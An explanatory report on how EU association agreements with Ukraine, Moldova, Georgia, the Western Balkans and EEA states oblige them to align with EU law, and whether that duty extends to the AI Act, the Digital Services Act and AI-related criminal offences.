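# How EU association agreements lead non-member states to adopt rules on AI and online safety

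## The EU, its neighbours and the rules at issue

The European Union (EU) has 27 member states, which make much of their law in common. Many countries outside it rewrite their own law to match. Some do so to sell into the EU market, but the EU's nearer neighbours usually do so because a treaty calls for it, because they hope to join, or both. In recent years the EU has legislated on personal data, online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI), so those neighbours have new laws to deal with. Whether a country's ties to the EU will eventually require it to write AI-related crimes into its penal code depends on several separate legal questions, and the answers can differ even for the same country.

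### EU law and its two main forms

The EU calls the whole of its law the *acquis*. The European Commission's *Acceding countries* defines it as the body of common rights and obligations that binds all the member states. It covers the treaties, the legislation made under them, the judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's declarations and resolutions, its foreign-policy instruments and its international agreements. The definition also describes the acquis as constantly evolving, which is important for AI. Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia signed their present agreements with the EU in 2014, ten years before the EU published its AI statute, so the negotiators did not have an AI law in mind.

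A state that wants to join the EU has to accept the EU's whole body of law. CVCE, a research centre on European integration, traces this principle to the first enlargement, when the Commission issued its 1967 opinion on the applications of the United Kingdom, Ireland, Denmark and Norway. Applicants had to accept the treaties, their political aims and every decision made since the treaties took effect. Negotiators can agree on transition periods, but lasting exceptions are rare.

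Most EU legislation takes the form of regulations or directives. According to the European Commission's *Types of EU law*, a regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, without national legislation. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's law on personal data, has applied in this way since May 2018. A directive sets a result but lets each state choose how to achieve it. The state must write the directive into its own law by a deadline, generally within two years. The NIS 2 Directive of 2022, for example, requires states to impose cybersecurity duties on operators in sectors such as energy, transport and health. States had until 17 October 2024 to pass the necessary laws, but most were late, and the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them the following month.

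The European Commission's *Implementing EU law* notes that regulations may still require member states to change national law and have national regulators apply the rules. Directives are easier than regulations for a country outside the EU to copy, because their drafters meant each member state's parliament to turn them into national law. A regulation presupposes EU institutions, databases and a common market, so a non-member that copies one word for word ends up with a statute full of references to bodies that have no power on its territory. Both of the laws described below are regulations.

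### Association, candidacy and membership

An association agreement is a treaty between the EU and a non-member under Article 217 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It establishes an association "involving reciprocal rights and obligations, common action and special procedure" (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2012). *Association Agreements* (2012), an encyclopedia entry by Witt, notes that the treaties do not define association any further and describes it as a special and privileged relationship with a certain balance of rights and duties. A joint ministerial body, the Association Council, usually runs the agreement and can take binding decisions under it.

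The EU has more than 20 of these agreements, with countries from Morocco to Ukraine, by the count in the Institute for Government's *UK–EU future relationship*. They differ enormously. Most of the rights and obligations come from the text of the individual agreement, as the same think tank explains in *Association agreements*, so the bare fact that a country has one says little about which EU laws it must follow. Van Elsuwege and Chamon (2019), in *The meaning of 'association' under EU law*, a study for the European Parliament, accordingly sort the agreements into types. Two types matter most here:

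- The six Western Balkan states have Stabilisation and Association Agreements (SAAs).
- Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia have association agreements that include a deep and comprehensive free trade area (AA/DCFTAs).

A European state becomes a candidate for EU membership when it applies and the leaders of the member states unanimously decide to recognise it as one. Unlike an association agreement, this decision does not produce a treaty. If the process advances, the candidate and the EU negotiate over 33 chapters of EU law, which the EU groups into six clusters. Any member state can block the major steps.

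A country can have an association agreement without being a candidate for membership, and the agreement may or may not be a step towards joining. Morocco has an agreement, but in 1987 the Council rejected its application to join because it is not in Europe. Türkiye's 1963 agreement expressly provided for possible accession, but the country did not become a candidate until 1999 (CVCE records both cases). The preamble of the *EU – Georgia Association Agreement* (2014) acknowledges Georgia's "European aspirations and European choice", but this wording does not commit the EU to anything.

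The three relationships also differ in what happens to a state that fails to adopt an EU law. The Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties. An associated state is in breach of its treaty, which sets the remedy, often consultation followed by some form of arbitration. A candidate that delays is not admitted to the EU, though the delay alone breaches no obligation. The prospect of membership can be a stronger incentive than a treaty duty, but only while the government wants to join and believes the EU will admit it. Only member states can vote on the laws in question.

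Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the EU's single market through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA), which is also an association agreement. The three states continually adopt new single-market law without seeking membership. Iceland did negotiate to join between 2010 and 2013 (Government of Iceland, *Government proposes referendum on whether to return to EU accession talks*, 2026), but its voters decided in August 2026 against resuming talks (Stezhensky, *Icelanders vote 52.8% to 47.2% against resuming EU membership negotiations*, 2026).

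Ten countries have pending applications to join the EU, and all but Kosovo hold candidate status, according to DW's *EU enlargement* (2026). The Commission assessed all ten on 4 November 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026) summarises its findings. Montenegro is furthest ahead. It had provisionally closed 21 negotiating chapters by that date and 25 by 19 November, when it closed the chapters on taxation and regional policy. The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026) explains that no chapter is final until all of them are, and that the EU may return to any of them.

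Ukraine and Moldova have moved in parallel, and in October both opened two more clusters, bringing the chapters under negotiation to 24 of 33, according to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026). Hungary then held up the last two clusters at four meetings in a row. On 20 November the member states' ambassadors approved the Commission's review of both countries' laws in those areas, according to h.ua's *Coreper погодив результати скринінгу кластерів 4 і 5 для України та Молдови* (2026). The member states must still agree unanimously on common positions before the clusters formally open, and their ministers next meet on 15 December. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

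| Country | Agreement | In force since | Accession status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | AA/DCFTA | 2017 | Candidate since 2022; four of six clusters open |
| Moldova | AA/DCFTA | 2016 | Candidate since 2022; four of six clusters open |
| Georgia | AA/DCFTA | 2016 | Candidate since 2023; process "de facto halted" |
| Albania | SAA | 2009 | Candidate since 2014; all clusters open |
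| Bosnia and Herzegovina | SAA | 2015 | Candidate since 2022; the Commission sees it "increasingly disengaging" |
| Kosovo | SAA | 2016 | Applied in 2022; not a candidate |
| Montenegro | SAA | 2010 | Candidate since 2010; 25 of 33 chapters provisionally closed |
| North Macedonia | SAA | 2004 | Candidate since 2005; has not adopted the constitutional amendments it promised |
| Serbia | SAA | 2013 | Candidate since 2012; no substantive progress in the past year |
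| Türkiye | Association agreement (Ankara Agreement) | 1964 | Candidate since 1999; talks at a standstill since 2018 |
| Norway | EEA Agreement | 1994 | Not an applicant |
| Iceland | EEA Agreement | 1994 | Voters rejected new talks in August 2026 |
| Liechtenstein | EEA Agreement | 1995 | Not an applicant |

The years given are when each agreement fully entered into force. The EU and its three eastern partners applied large parts of their agreements provisionally from 2014.

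In this table, closer legal ties to the EU do not go with better membership prospects. Georgia has the same type of agreement as Ukraine and Moldova, but the Commission calls it "a candidate country in name only". Norway is not a candidate but follows more EU law than most candidates do. These differences may make it possible to separate the effect of a treaty from the effect of wanting to join. If Georgia stops following new EU digital law while Moldova keeps following it under a very similar treaty, the treaty is probably not why Moldova does so.

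### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The AI Act, a regulation of 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, and requires transparency for certain others. Most systems fall outside these categories. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, among them social scoring and, since December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. National authorities enforce most of the act, and the Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU amended the act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules,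 partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, gives August 2028 as the expected date for the act to take full effect.

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation that has applied in full since February 2024, governs online intermediaries, from web hosts to social networks. They must let users report illegal content, give reasons when they remove something and offer a way to complain. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks of their services, for instance to minors or elections. The Commission supervises these largest services, and a national authority in each member state, the Digital Services Coordinator, leads supervision of the rest. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The act leaves the definition of illegal content to other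 EU law and the law of each member state, so a country could copy the entire act and still have no rule against AI-generated sexual imagery.

### Crimes and administrative fines

A criminal offence is conduct for which the state can prosecute someone in a criminal court and punish them if they are convicted, in serious cases with prison. The prosecution has to prove its case, usually including intent or at least negligence, and a conviction goes on the person's record. An administrative fine normally comes from a regulator, without a prosecutor. The recipient is often a company, and a court reviews the fine only if the recipient challenges it. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in its first such decision under the Digital Services Act. This was an administrative fine, so it did not give anyone at X a criminal conviction.

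A company risks an administrative fine under the AI Act if it puts an app on the EU market that "undresses" people in photographs. The Act does not cover a student who uses the app on a classmate's picture and posts the result, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Punishing the student would require a criminal statute. A country could have either kind of rule without the other.

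The line between administrative and criminal penalties is less clear than these two cases suggest. Since its *Engel* judgment of 1976, the European Court of Human Rights has considered the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the penalty's label in national law. A heavy "administrative" fine can therefore bring with it the fair-trial guarantees of a criminal case. National systems also differ. Danish courts impose data-protection fines as criminal penalties, while elsewhere a regulator would impose them, and Ukraine's code of administrative offences allows up to 15 days of detention. A provision modelled on the AI Act may therefore look more or less penal once it is written into national law. In the argument below, "criminal" refers only to offences in the strict sense, which involve prosecution and conviction. If every fine counted as criminal, the AI Act would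 by definition have spread criminal law to every country that adopted its rules.

### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument that association with the EU leads to AI-related criminal law goes like this:

1. Association agreements oblige the states that sign them to approximate their laws to EU law, meaning to change national law until it matches.
2. This duty reaches the EU's rules on AI.
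3. EU law requires member states to make certain AI-related conduct a crime.
4. That requirement also reaches states outside the EU.
5. Those states adopt the offences and enforce them.

The weak point is the step from the second premise to the fourth. The second could be true because an agreement covers the AI Act, which works through administrative fines, while the third could be true because of a different EU law that an association agreement never mentions. The conclusion still wouldn't follow. The fourth premise is meant to rule out this possibility, and it needs its own evidence.

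An argument with five premises is fragile even when each premise looks sound. If each has a four-in-five chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The actual odds differ by country, since the first premise depends on the wording of each agreement and the fifth on each parliament and its prosecutors.

A new offence in the Albanian or Moldovan penal code, for example, would not by itself show that association led to the change. Parliaments also criminalise conduct for other reasons, such as a scandal at a local school or a treaty unrelated to the EU. To attribute the offence to association, one would want evidence that it derives from an EU text, such as a reference in the bill's explanatory note, a definition that follows the EU wording, or a commitment made in the accession talks before the bill.

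## The duty to approximate national law in association agreements

How far an association agreement obliges a state to approximate its laws depends first on the verb the agreement uses. A state that must "endeavour to ensure" that its laws are compatible with EU law only has to make an effort, so it can meet this duty even if its laws remain incompatible. If the agreement instead says that the state must write a named directive into its law within three years, the state has to achieve that result. The state's obligations also depend on which EU acts the agreement covers, whether the state must follow later changes to those acts, and who decides whether it has broken the agreement. These terms vary widely between agreements, and sometimes within a single agreement.

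### The Western Balkans: a duty to try

The agreement that the European Union and Albania signed in 2006 is a fairly typical SAA. Under Article 70, Albania "shall endeavour to ensure" that its existing and future laws gradually become compatible with the acquis, which obliges it only to try. Its duty to enforce its legislation is stricter, because under the next sentence Albania "shall ensure" that it properly implements and enforces that legislation.

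This clause is older than the SAAs. Komarova and Łazowski (2023), in *Switching Gear*, a study of how Ukraine approximates its law, trace it to the agreements that the EU made with Poland, Hungary and other central European states in the 1990s. Ukraine's first agreement with the EU, from 1994, also had it. Komarova and Łazowski read the clause as a duty to act, not to achieve a particular result. The central European states still adopted nearly all of EU law and joined the EU in 2004 and 2007, so such a clause does not prevent thorough approximation. The clause was probably not the main reason they did so, since they were working towards membership.

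Article 70 is also vague about which EU laws it covers. Its second paragraph extends approximation to all the elements of the acquis "referred to in this Agreement" by the end of a transitional period, which Article 6 limits to ten years. Under the third paragraph, Albania starts with priority areas such as competition, public procurement, consumer protection and data protection, and then moves on to "the remaining parts of the acquis". The duty could therefore be read as limited to the subjects the agreement mentions or as eventually covering the whole acquis. No annex lists the acts covered, and Komarova and Łazowski compare planning under such clauses to fishing in the dark. Albania and the Commission are instead to agree on a programme.

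Article 70 of Albania's SAA requires the country to try to align its future legislation with the acquis. Because the acquis changes all the time, this duty arguably extends to new EU laws without any amendment to the agreement. People often call the SAAs static because they have no procedure for adding new EU laws. That description is partly right, since Albania's SAA has no step that turns a new EU law into a specific obligation with a deadline.

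Other articles of the agreement between the European Union and Albania use stronger verbs:

- **Transport (Article 59):** Albania "shall adapt" its rules to EU law "existing at any time", insofar as this opens markets and helps people and goods to move. This is as clear a case of dynamic approximation as any in the later agreements.
- **Personal data (Article 79):** Albania "shall harmonise" its law with EU law from the day the agreement enters into force, and must set up independent supervisors with enough money and staff.
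- **Competition and state aid (Article 71):** the parties assess anti-competitive practices and subsidies by the criteria that the EU applies under its own treaty.
- **Broadcasting (Article 102):** Albania "shall harmonise" its legislation with the acquis.
- **Telecoms (Article 104):** the parties cooperate with the "ultimate objective" that Albania adopts the EU's rules within a year.

The article on the information society, the part of the agreement most relevant to the internet, imposes a weaker duty. Under it, cooperation "shall mainly support" Albania's gradual alignment. On crime, the agreement provides for cooperation but does not list EU offences for Albania to adopt.

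If Albania failed to meet this duty, the EU would first have to take the matter to the Stabilisation and Association Council under Article 119. That body can settle a dispute with a binding decision, but it decides by agreement between the parties, so Albania would have to consent to a finding against itself. If the parties cannot agree, Article 126 allows the EU to take "appropriate measures", with priority for those that least disturb the agreement. No independent body checks whether the EU is right. Some later SAAs, including Montenegro's and Serbia's, add an arbitration protocol. It covers trade and parts of the rules on services, but not the general duty to approximate, and the arbitrators may not interpret the acquis. The EU can also hold up a candidate's accession, which is a simpler sanction.

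### Ukraine: listed acts and deadlines

The two types of agreement differ most clearly where they use the same words. On technical standards for products, Albania and Ukraine both undertake to "take the necessary measures in order to gradually achieve conformity" with the EU's rules. Article 75 of Albania's agreement follows this with provisions on promotion and assistance. Article 56 of Ukraine's agreement also requires Ukraine to incorporate the relevant EU acts according to a timetable in an annex and to report on its progress every year. If Ukraine misses a date, it must name a new one. It may amend its laws in the listed areas only to bring them closer to the EU's. Because the annex sets dates, it is possible to check on any given day whether Ukraine has done what it promised.

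Annexes of this kind appear throughout the agreement, including outside the part on trade. Article 353 of the EU–Ukraine agreement, for example, ties tax approximation to Annex XXVIII. Article 474 is a general clause under which Ukraine "shall carry out gradual approximation" to EU law. It refers back to the commitments in three titles of the agreement, on trade, economic cooperation and financial cooperation, and adds no new subjects to them. Komarova and Łazowski accordingly find no horizontal approximation clause in Ukraine's agreement, meaning one that covers the acquis as a whole. The wording of Article 474 is nonetheless similar to that of Albania's Article 70, with a firmer verb.

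Albania only has to try to align its laws with EU law, but this duty may be very wide. Ukraine's duty is strict but covers only the laws listed in its agreement's annexes. A new EU law that appears in no annex may therefore fall under Albania's duty but not Ukraine's, so Ukraine's duties on AI depend on how the annexes are updated.

The EU-Ukraine Association Agreement has no single procedure for updating its annexes. Under the general rule in Article 463, the Association Council "may update or amend" them to take account of changes in EU law. Komarova and Łazowski conclude from this wording that updates are voluntary, and they say the annexes have so far been updated at a snail's pace. They list ten revisions up to 2023, four of which concern tariffs, export duties, rules of origin or poultry rather than EU laws that Ukraine has to adopt. As a result, parts of the annexes are out of date.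 Ukraine is free to adopt newer EU laws without waiting for an update, but they point out that this can cost its businesses more than following the older rules.

Dynamic approximation can properly be called a duty only in the few sectors with stricter procedures. In energy, the Commission must promptly tell Ukraine about changes to the listed EU acts, and Ukraine must take any action necessary to reflect them. In telecoms, financial services, postal services and international maritime transport, the joint Trade Committee "shall add" new acts to the lists within three months.

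Komarova and Łazowski nonetheless think that Ukraine must now adopt all of EU law. They base this on Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, the accession article, while conceding that no binding provision explicitly requires it. They also cite the legal scholar Eugeniusz Piontek, who argued in 1997 that the soft clauses in the central European agreements became strict duties once those countries applied to join. This is a reasonable account of how the EU and its candidates behave, but Article 49 sets conditions for admission, not duties for applicants. The pressure on Ukraine to adopt EU law in areas that no annex covers therefore comes from its candidacy and would end if it withdrew its application, though its duties under the annexes would remain.

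### Arbitration and its limits

Either side can take a dispute over the trade part of Ukraine's agreement to an independent arbitration panel, and the other cannot block this. If the dispute depends on the meaning of an EU law that Ukraine has undertaken to adopt, Article 322 requires the panel to ask the Court of Justice of the EU for a ruling, which binds the panel even though Ukraine has no judge on that court. If the losing side does not comply, the other may suspend trade benefits. The EU has used arbitration against Ukraine over its ban on exporting unprocessed timber, which the panel found incompatible with the agreement in December 2020. That case concerned a trade barrier rather than a failure to approximate national law.

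Outside trade, Ukraine's agreement looks much more like Albania's. Disputes go to the Association Council, where both sides have to agree. Under Article 478, which Komarova and Łazowski quote, an aggrieved party may not then suspend the other side's trade rights unless that side has renounced the agreement unlawfully or violated one of its essential elements, such as human rights or the rule of law. If Ukraine failed to adopt a tax directive on time, the EU could complain and take other measures, but it could not raise tariffs in response. The same limit applies to the agreement's title on justice, where the duties are mostly to cooperate.

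### The European Economic Area: one act at a time

The EEA Agreement leaves the least room for discretion. Its annexes list the EU's single-market legislation, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein must make those acts part of their own law. When the EU adopts a new act relevant to the EEA, a joint committee decides whether to add it to the annexes and with what adjustments. Article 102 requires the committee to decide as close as possible to the EU's adoption of the act, so that the same rules can apply across the EEA at the same time. The committee handles each act separately, and several hundred are usually waiting.

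The committee decides by consensus, and the three states must take a joint position, so any of them can block an act. If the committee reaches no decision within the time limit, generally six months, the affected part of the annex is due to be provisionally suspended after a further six months, unless the committee decides otherwise. If one state rejects a telecoms law, all three may therefore lose market access that depends on related laws. Norway came close to this in 2011, when its government said it would not accept an EU directive on postal services. A new government dropped the objection two years later, before any suspension.

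Enforcement is also closer to the EU's own. The independent EFTA Surveillance Authority monitors the three states and can take them to the EFTA Court. The court's judgments are binding, but unlike the Court of Justice, it cannot fine a state for ignoring them. All this applies only to the subjects that the EEA agreement covers, which do not include agricultural policy, the customs union, taxation or most criminal law.

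| | Albania's SAA | Ukraine's AA/DCFTA | EEA Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | "Endeavour to ensure" compatibility; firmer verbs in some sectors | Adopt listed acts, mostly by set dates | Make listed acts part of national law |
| Coverage | Possibly the whole acquis, without a list | The annexes, mainly on trade and economic regulation | Single-market law |
| New EU acts | No procedure for adding them | Association Council "may" add them; Trade Committee "shall" in four service sectors | Joint committee adds them one by one |
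| Disputes | Ministers, by agreement | Arbitration for trade, with EU law questions going to the Court of Justice; ministers for the rest | Surveillance authority and court |
| Sanction | "Appropriate measures" | Suspension of trade benefits, for trade disputes only | Binding judgment; loss of the affected part of the annex if states refuse an act |

### How Ukraine joined the EU's roaming area

Mobile roaming is a good test of the strictest clauses in Ukraine's agreement because travellers can check the result on their phone bills. Under the EU's "roam like at home" rules, people pay their domestic price for calls, messages and data in other member states. A country outside the EU can't obtain this by copying the EU regulation. When a Ukrainian customer uses a phone in Poland, the Polish network charges the customer's operator a wholesale price. Ukraine's parliament can't cap that price,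 so the EU has to extend its own caps to Ukraine.

The European Union's *Regulatory Approximation*, Annex XVII to the agreement, sets out the route to that. It covers the four service sectors mentioned above and lists the EU acts for each in an appendix. Ukraine has to adopt a listed regulation as such, but it can choose the form and method of implementing a directive. The EEA Agreement uses the same formula. Another appendix adapts the wording of the acts so that, for example, a reference to the member states includes Ukraine. It also states that Ukraine does not become a member of the EU bodies that the acts mention.

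The first step was to bring the list up to date. In December 2018 the EU adopted the European Electronic Communications Code, a directive that replaced most of the telecoms law on Ukraine's list. Although the Trade Committee has three months to add a new act, it did not update the telecoms appendix until 22 November 2021. The annex does not specify when the three months begin, so the committee may not have missed a formal deadline, but the gap of nearly three years shows that updates are not automatic. Ukraine's parliament had already passed a law modelled on the Code in December 2020, before the treaty required it. The committee amended the appendix again on 24 April 2023 to include the current version of the EU's roaming regulation, which the EU had adopted in April 2022.

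Ukraine then had to write the rules into its own law and show that it could supervise them. Under Article 4 of the annex, Ukraine tells the EU when it considers a sector ready, and the EU assesses the sector in cooperation with Ukraine. If the EU is not satisfied, it recommends improvements, sets a period for making them and assesses again. If it is satisfied, it informs the Trade Committee, which "may decide" that the two sides will grant each other internal market treatment. This means neither side restricts the other's companies from setting up or providing services in that sector. It does not give individuals a right to move to the EU or to work there on their own account. For financial services, Ukraine must also first free capital movements to the same extent as the EU.

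Even a perfect assessment does not give Ukraine access, because the EU and Ukraine must also agree in the Trade Committee. The EU's representatives there need a position adopted by the member states' ministers. The two sides made the decision on roaming in 2025, and Ukraine joined the roaming area on 1 January 2026. Many Ukrainians had already been paying less for roaming since 2022, when operators in the EU and Ukraine voluntarily cut their charges after Russia's full-scale invasion.

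Once a sector has internal market treatment, the duty to keep up with EU law becomes much stricter. According to the annex, the EU notifies Ukraine of each new act, and the Trade Committee again has three months to add it. Ukraine must apply a new regulation within three months of its entry into force in the EU, and a directive within three months of the member states' deadline, unless the committee decides otherwise. Ukraine can ask for a temporary exemption in exceptional circumstances. If the two sides cannot agree to add an act, the EU may suspend internal market treatment in that sector, and Ukraine can challenge the suspension as disproportionate before an arbitration panel. Before 2026 Ukraine had no such treatment to lose, so the slow updates to the telecoms list had no direct consequences for it, but a similar delay now could bring roaming charges back.

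### The Western Balkan route to the same result

Albania had an earlier date for adopting EU telecoms law than Ukraine. Its agreement entered into force in 2009, and Article 104 set the goal of adopting the EU's rules within a year. But the agreement has no clause granting Albania anything like internal market treatment in return. For services in general, Article 57 only requires the Stabilisation and Association Council, after five years, to take the measures necessary to open the market progressively, taking account of progress in approximation.

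The six Western Balkan governments therefore had to look outside their SAAs. In 2019 they signed a regional agreement to end roaming charges among themselves. *Pathways to Gradual Integration* (Zeneli and Smolica, 2026), a study for the research organisation Re-ACT Lab, describes a voluntary arrangement with telecoms operators for roaming between the region and the EU. The arrangement lowers price caps in stages and is supposed to remove the extra charges by 2028. No association agreement would oblige operators to keep following it.

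Ukraine had a treaty procedure under its AA/DCFTA for joining the roaming area, and it joined at least two years earlier. Moldova's case suggests that the procedure did not make the difference, because Moldova joined on the same day as Ukraine although the agreement it signed in 2014 did not provide for internal market treatment in telecoms. The EU's wish to support both countries during the war probably mattered at least as much as the text of Annex XVII.

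### The "self-executing legal automaton"

Zeneli and Smolica draw a much stronger conclusion from the comparison, that the AA/DCFTA "functions as a self-executing legal automaton", while the SAA is a static framework that needs outside help from the EU, such as the Growth Plan that pays Western Balkan governments for reforms. They base this mainly on the texts of Albania's and Ukraine's agreements. If they are right, the first premise of the argument about AI-related crime holds almost automatically for Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia, because the annexes would change whenever EU law did, and national law would have to follow.

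However, several of the study's references do not match the treaties. The clearest case is a table on capital and the movement of people, where the AA/DCFTA column repeats the SAA column word for word, including the Albanian article numbers. The table cites Article 46 for the rights of Ukrainian workers, but those rights are in Article 17 of Ukraine's agreement, and Article 46 is about anti-dumping duties.

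| Subject | Zeneli and Smolica | Treaty text |
|---|---|---|
| Albania: agreements on product conformity | Article 80 | Article 75 (Article 80 is about visas, borders and migration) |
| Albania: cross-border services | Article 59 | Article 57 (Article 59 is about transport) |
| Albania: public tenders | EU firms had immediate access in Albania; Albanian firms had no clear path to EU tenders | Albanian firms had immediate access to EU tenders; EU firms not established in Albania could wait up to four years |
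| Ukraine: portfolio investment and loans | Delayed, under Article 61 | Free from entry into force, under Article 145 |
| Ukraine: managers and specialists | Article 85 in the text; no specific guarantees in the table | The section begins at Article 97, and Article 98 covers key personnel |
| Ukraine: updating the annexes | Article 463 requires continuous alignment | The Association Council "may" update them |
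| Ukraine: agreement on product conformity | Mandatory once the EU has verified alignment | Needs an EU check and the agreement of both parties |

Only some of these mistakes favour the study's thesis. The repeated column makes Ukraine's agreement look weaker than it is and contradicts the study's own text, which describes Ukraine's rules on capital and business travel as the more generous. But the error on public tenders and the claim that Albanian professionals have no treaty protection make Albania's agreement look worse than it is. Article 55 of the agreement between the European Union and Albania entitles companies established in the other party's territory to employ their own key personnel there, subject to conditions. The study also says that the EU could only challenge Albanian subsidies by suspending the whole agreement, but Article 71 allows "appropriate measures" against a particular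 practice after consultation, or thirty working days after one side has requested consultation.

The last two rows of the table matter most because the word "automaton" depends on them. Article 57 of the EU-Ukraine association agreement covers a planned agreement on industrial products, which would let Ukrainian goods circulate in the EU as if they were made in a member state. The study calls this a treaty right that follows once Ukraine has aligned its rules. The text does commit the parties to adding the agreement, but only "once they have agreed" that Ukraine's laws, institutions and standards are fully aligned, and then through the procedure for amending the treaty. The EU would be acting in bad faith if it refused for no reason, but it can disagree about whether Ukraine is ready, and it has no deadline for deciding.

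Access to public tenders works in a similar way. Ukraine and the EU open their markets to each other in phases, each tied to a set of laws that Ukraine has to adopt. The Trade Committee assesses the quality of those laws and how Ukraine applies them, then decides when the next phase begins. Ukrainian companies can see in advance what their government has to do, which may well give them a reason to lobby for reform, as Zeneli and Smolica argue.

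"Self-executing" also has a narrower legal meaning, which is that courts can apply a treaty provision without further legislation. Zeneli and Smolica describe the market-access rights under the AA/DCFTAs as judicially enforceable. But when the Council of the EU approved Ukraine's agreement, it specified that nobody can rely on the agreement directly in the courts of the EU or its member states. A Ukrainian company that believes it has earned access to the German market therefore cannot sue for it there, and has to persuade its government to raise the matter with the EU. Komarova and Łazowski report, however, that Ukrainian courts have applied provisions of the agreement directly.

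The study's comparison is still partly right, because Ukraine's agreement names the acts, sets dates and provides for independent arbitration, while Albania's mostly does not. Komarova and Łazowski themselves call the updating of Annex XVII "almost automatic", and the wording supports that description for the annex's four sectors, although the dates of the telecoms updates do not. But the study wrongly treats the whole agreement as if it worked like those sectors. Even in telecoms, Ukraine needed two updates to a list, new national legislation, an EU assessment and a joint decision before its citizens could roam at domestic prices, and either side could have delayed the process at several points.

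Zeneli and Smolica qualify their claim by noting that both types of agreement predate the Digital Services Act and that neither provides a ready-made mechanism for bringing these countries into the EU's current digital market.

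## AI and platform rules in the agreements and in accession talks

The 2014 association agreements with Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia predate the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, so their annexes originally reflected EU digital law as it stood around 2010. Some of that law deals with subjects the Digital Services Act now covers, so the original annexes are closer to current EU law on platforms than on AI.

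### The digital acts in the annexes

Telecoms has the most detailed list of EU acts. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), on amending Ukraine's telecoms appendix, lists five acts as the EU's roaming law: the European Electronic Communications Code, the 2022 roaming regulation, the regulation that set up the EU's body of telecoms regulators, and two technical acts on fair use and on what operators charge each other for connecting calls.

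The telecoms annexes of the Moldovan and Georgian agreements also list the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, under which a web host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts promptly once it finds out. Ukraine's agreement has articles on electronic commerce in which the two sides promise to discuss the liability of intermediaries such as web hosts. The Digital Services Act later replaced the directive's liability rules with nearly identical ones and added complaint procedures, risk assessments and a system of supervision. A country that fully implements the old directive therefore has liability rules close to those in the Digital Services Act, but very little of the rest.

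All three agreements list the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, but in a version from before 2018, when the EU extended it to video-sharing platforms such as YouTube. Moldova and Georgia must protect personal data at least to the level of the EU's 1995 directive, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since replaced. Ukraine's agreement names no EU act on data protection and provides only for cooperation. The original annexes list no law on AI.

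### Whether the agreements can catch up

A general approximation clause could in theory require a country to align its law with an EU act that no annex mentions. Article 70 of Albania's agreement might do this for the AI Act if it is read as covering the whole acquis. The ten-year transitional period ended in 2019, before the EU proposed the AI Act, but nothing in the article suggests that the duty ended with it. The general clauses in the other three agreements add no duties beyond those agreements' specific commitments.

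Updating an annex would create a firmer duty, because such a change binds both sides under Article 465 once the Trade Committee adopts it. The 2025 amendment on roaming is an example. Ukraine told the EU on 7 November 2024 that it was ready for an assessment of its telecoms law. Its timetable for adopting the Code expired on 31 December, and the Commission proposed a new timetable in February.

Because of the war, the European Commission also proposed extra time for three provisions of the Code, two of which protect the independence of the telecoms regulator. So a list of EU laws with fixed dates can still be negotiated when both sides want a result.

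The same committee could add the Digital Services Act to Ukraine's telecoms appendix, and arguably should, because the act applies to internet access providers as well as platforms, and under Annex XVII the committee "shall add" new acts in the sector. But most of the act's duties fall on websites and apps, which are not telecoms services in the usual sense. Both positions are defensible, and no court has had to decide between them.

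The AI Act would fit better among the rules on technical standards for products. The EU modelled the act's high-risk rules on its laws for toys, lifts and machinery, under which a manufacturer checks a product against set requirements, sometimes with an outside testing body, and marks it as compliant before selling it. Ukraine's agreement lists many such laws in the annex to Article 56, but that annex falls under the weaker rule, by which the Association Council "may" update the list.

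The parties do not appear to have used either route. The updates to Ukraine's telecoms list in 2021, 2023 and 2025 dealt with the Code and roaming. Moldova's telecoms annex has also changed. In its action list for the accession talks, the Government of Moldova cites a version dated 6 October 2023 as the source of a planned order on technical standards for networks.

The parties probably have little reason to hurry to update the annexes, because the accession talks with Ukraine and Moldova already cover everything that a fully updated annex would list. Georgia, whose accession process has stopped, has only the annexes. If we consider only the agreements, therefore, the second premise is false for the AI Act in all three countries. In the Western Balkans it holds only weakly, because the agreements only require countries to try to align their laws with EU law.

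### How a candidate comes to accept new EU law

The acquis a candidate must accept includes acts the EU adopts during the talks. Albania's record on Chapter 10, which covers digital transformation and media, illustrates this with laws that did not exist when the process began.

The first step is screening. The Commission presents the EU's law at an explanatory meeting, and the candidate explains how its own law compares at a later bilateral meeting. European Movement Albania's *Cluster 3* gives the dates of Albania's screening for Chapter 10. The explanatory meeting took place in November 2019, before either the Digital Services Act or the AI Act had been proposed. The Commission gave an update on 17 October 2022, ten days before the EU published the Digital Services Act. The bilateral meeting followed in early 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, and the screening report came out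 in February 2025. By then both acts were law, and Albania had to accept them along with the rest of the chapter.

The candidate then submits a negotiating position, in which it accepts the acquis as it stands on a set date and requests any transition periods it wants. For Albania's third cluster, competitiveness and inclusive growth, that date was 28 February 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *European Union Common Position* (2025). The AI Act had been in force since August 2024, although most of its rules did not yet apply.

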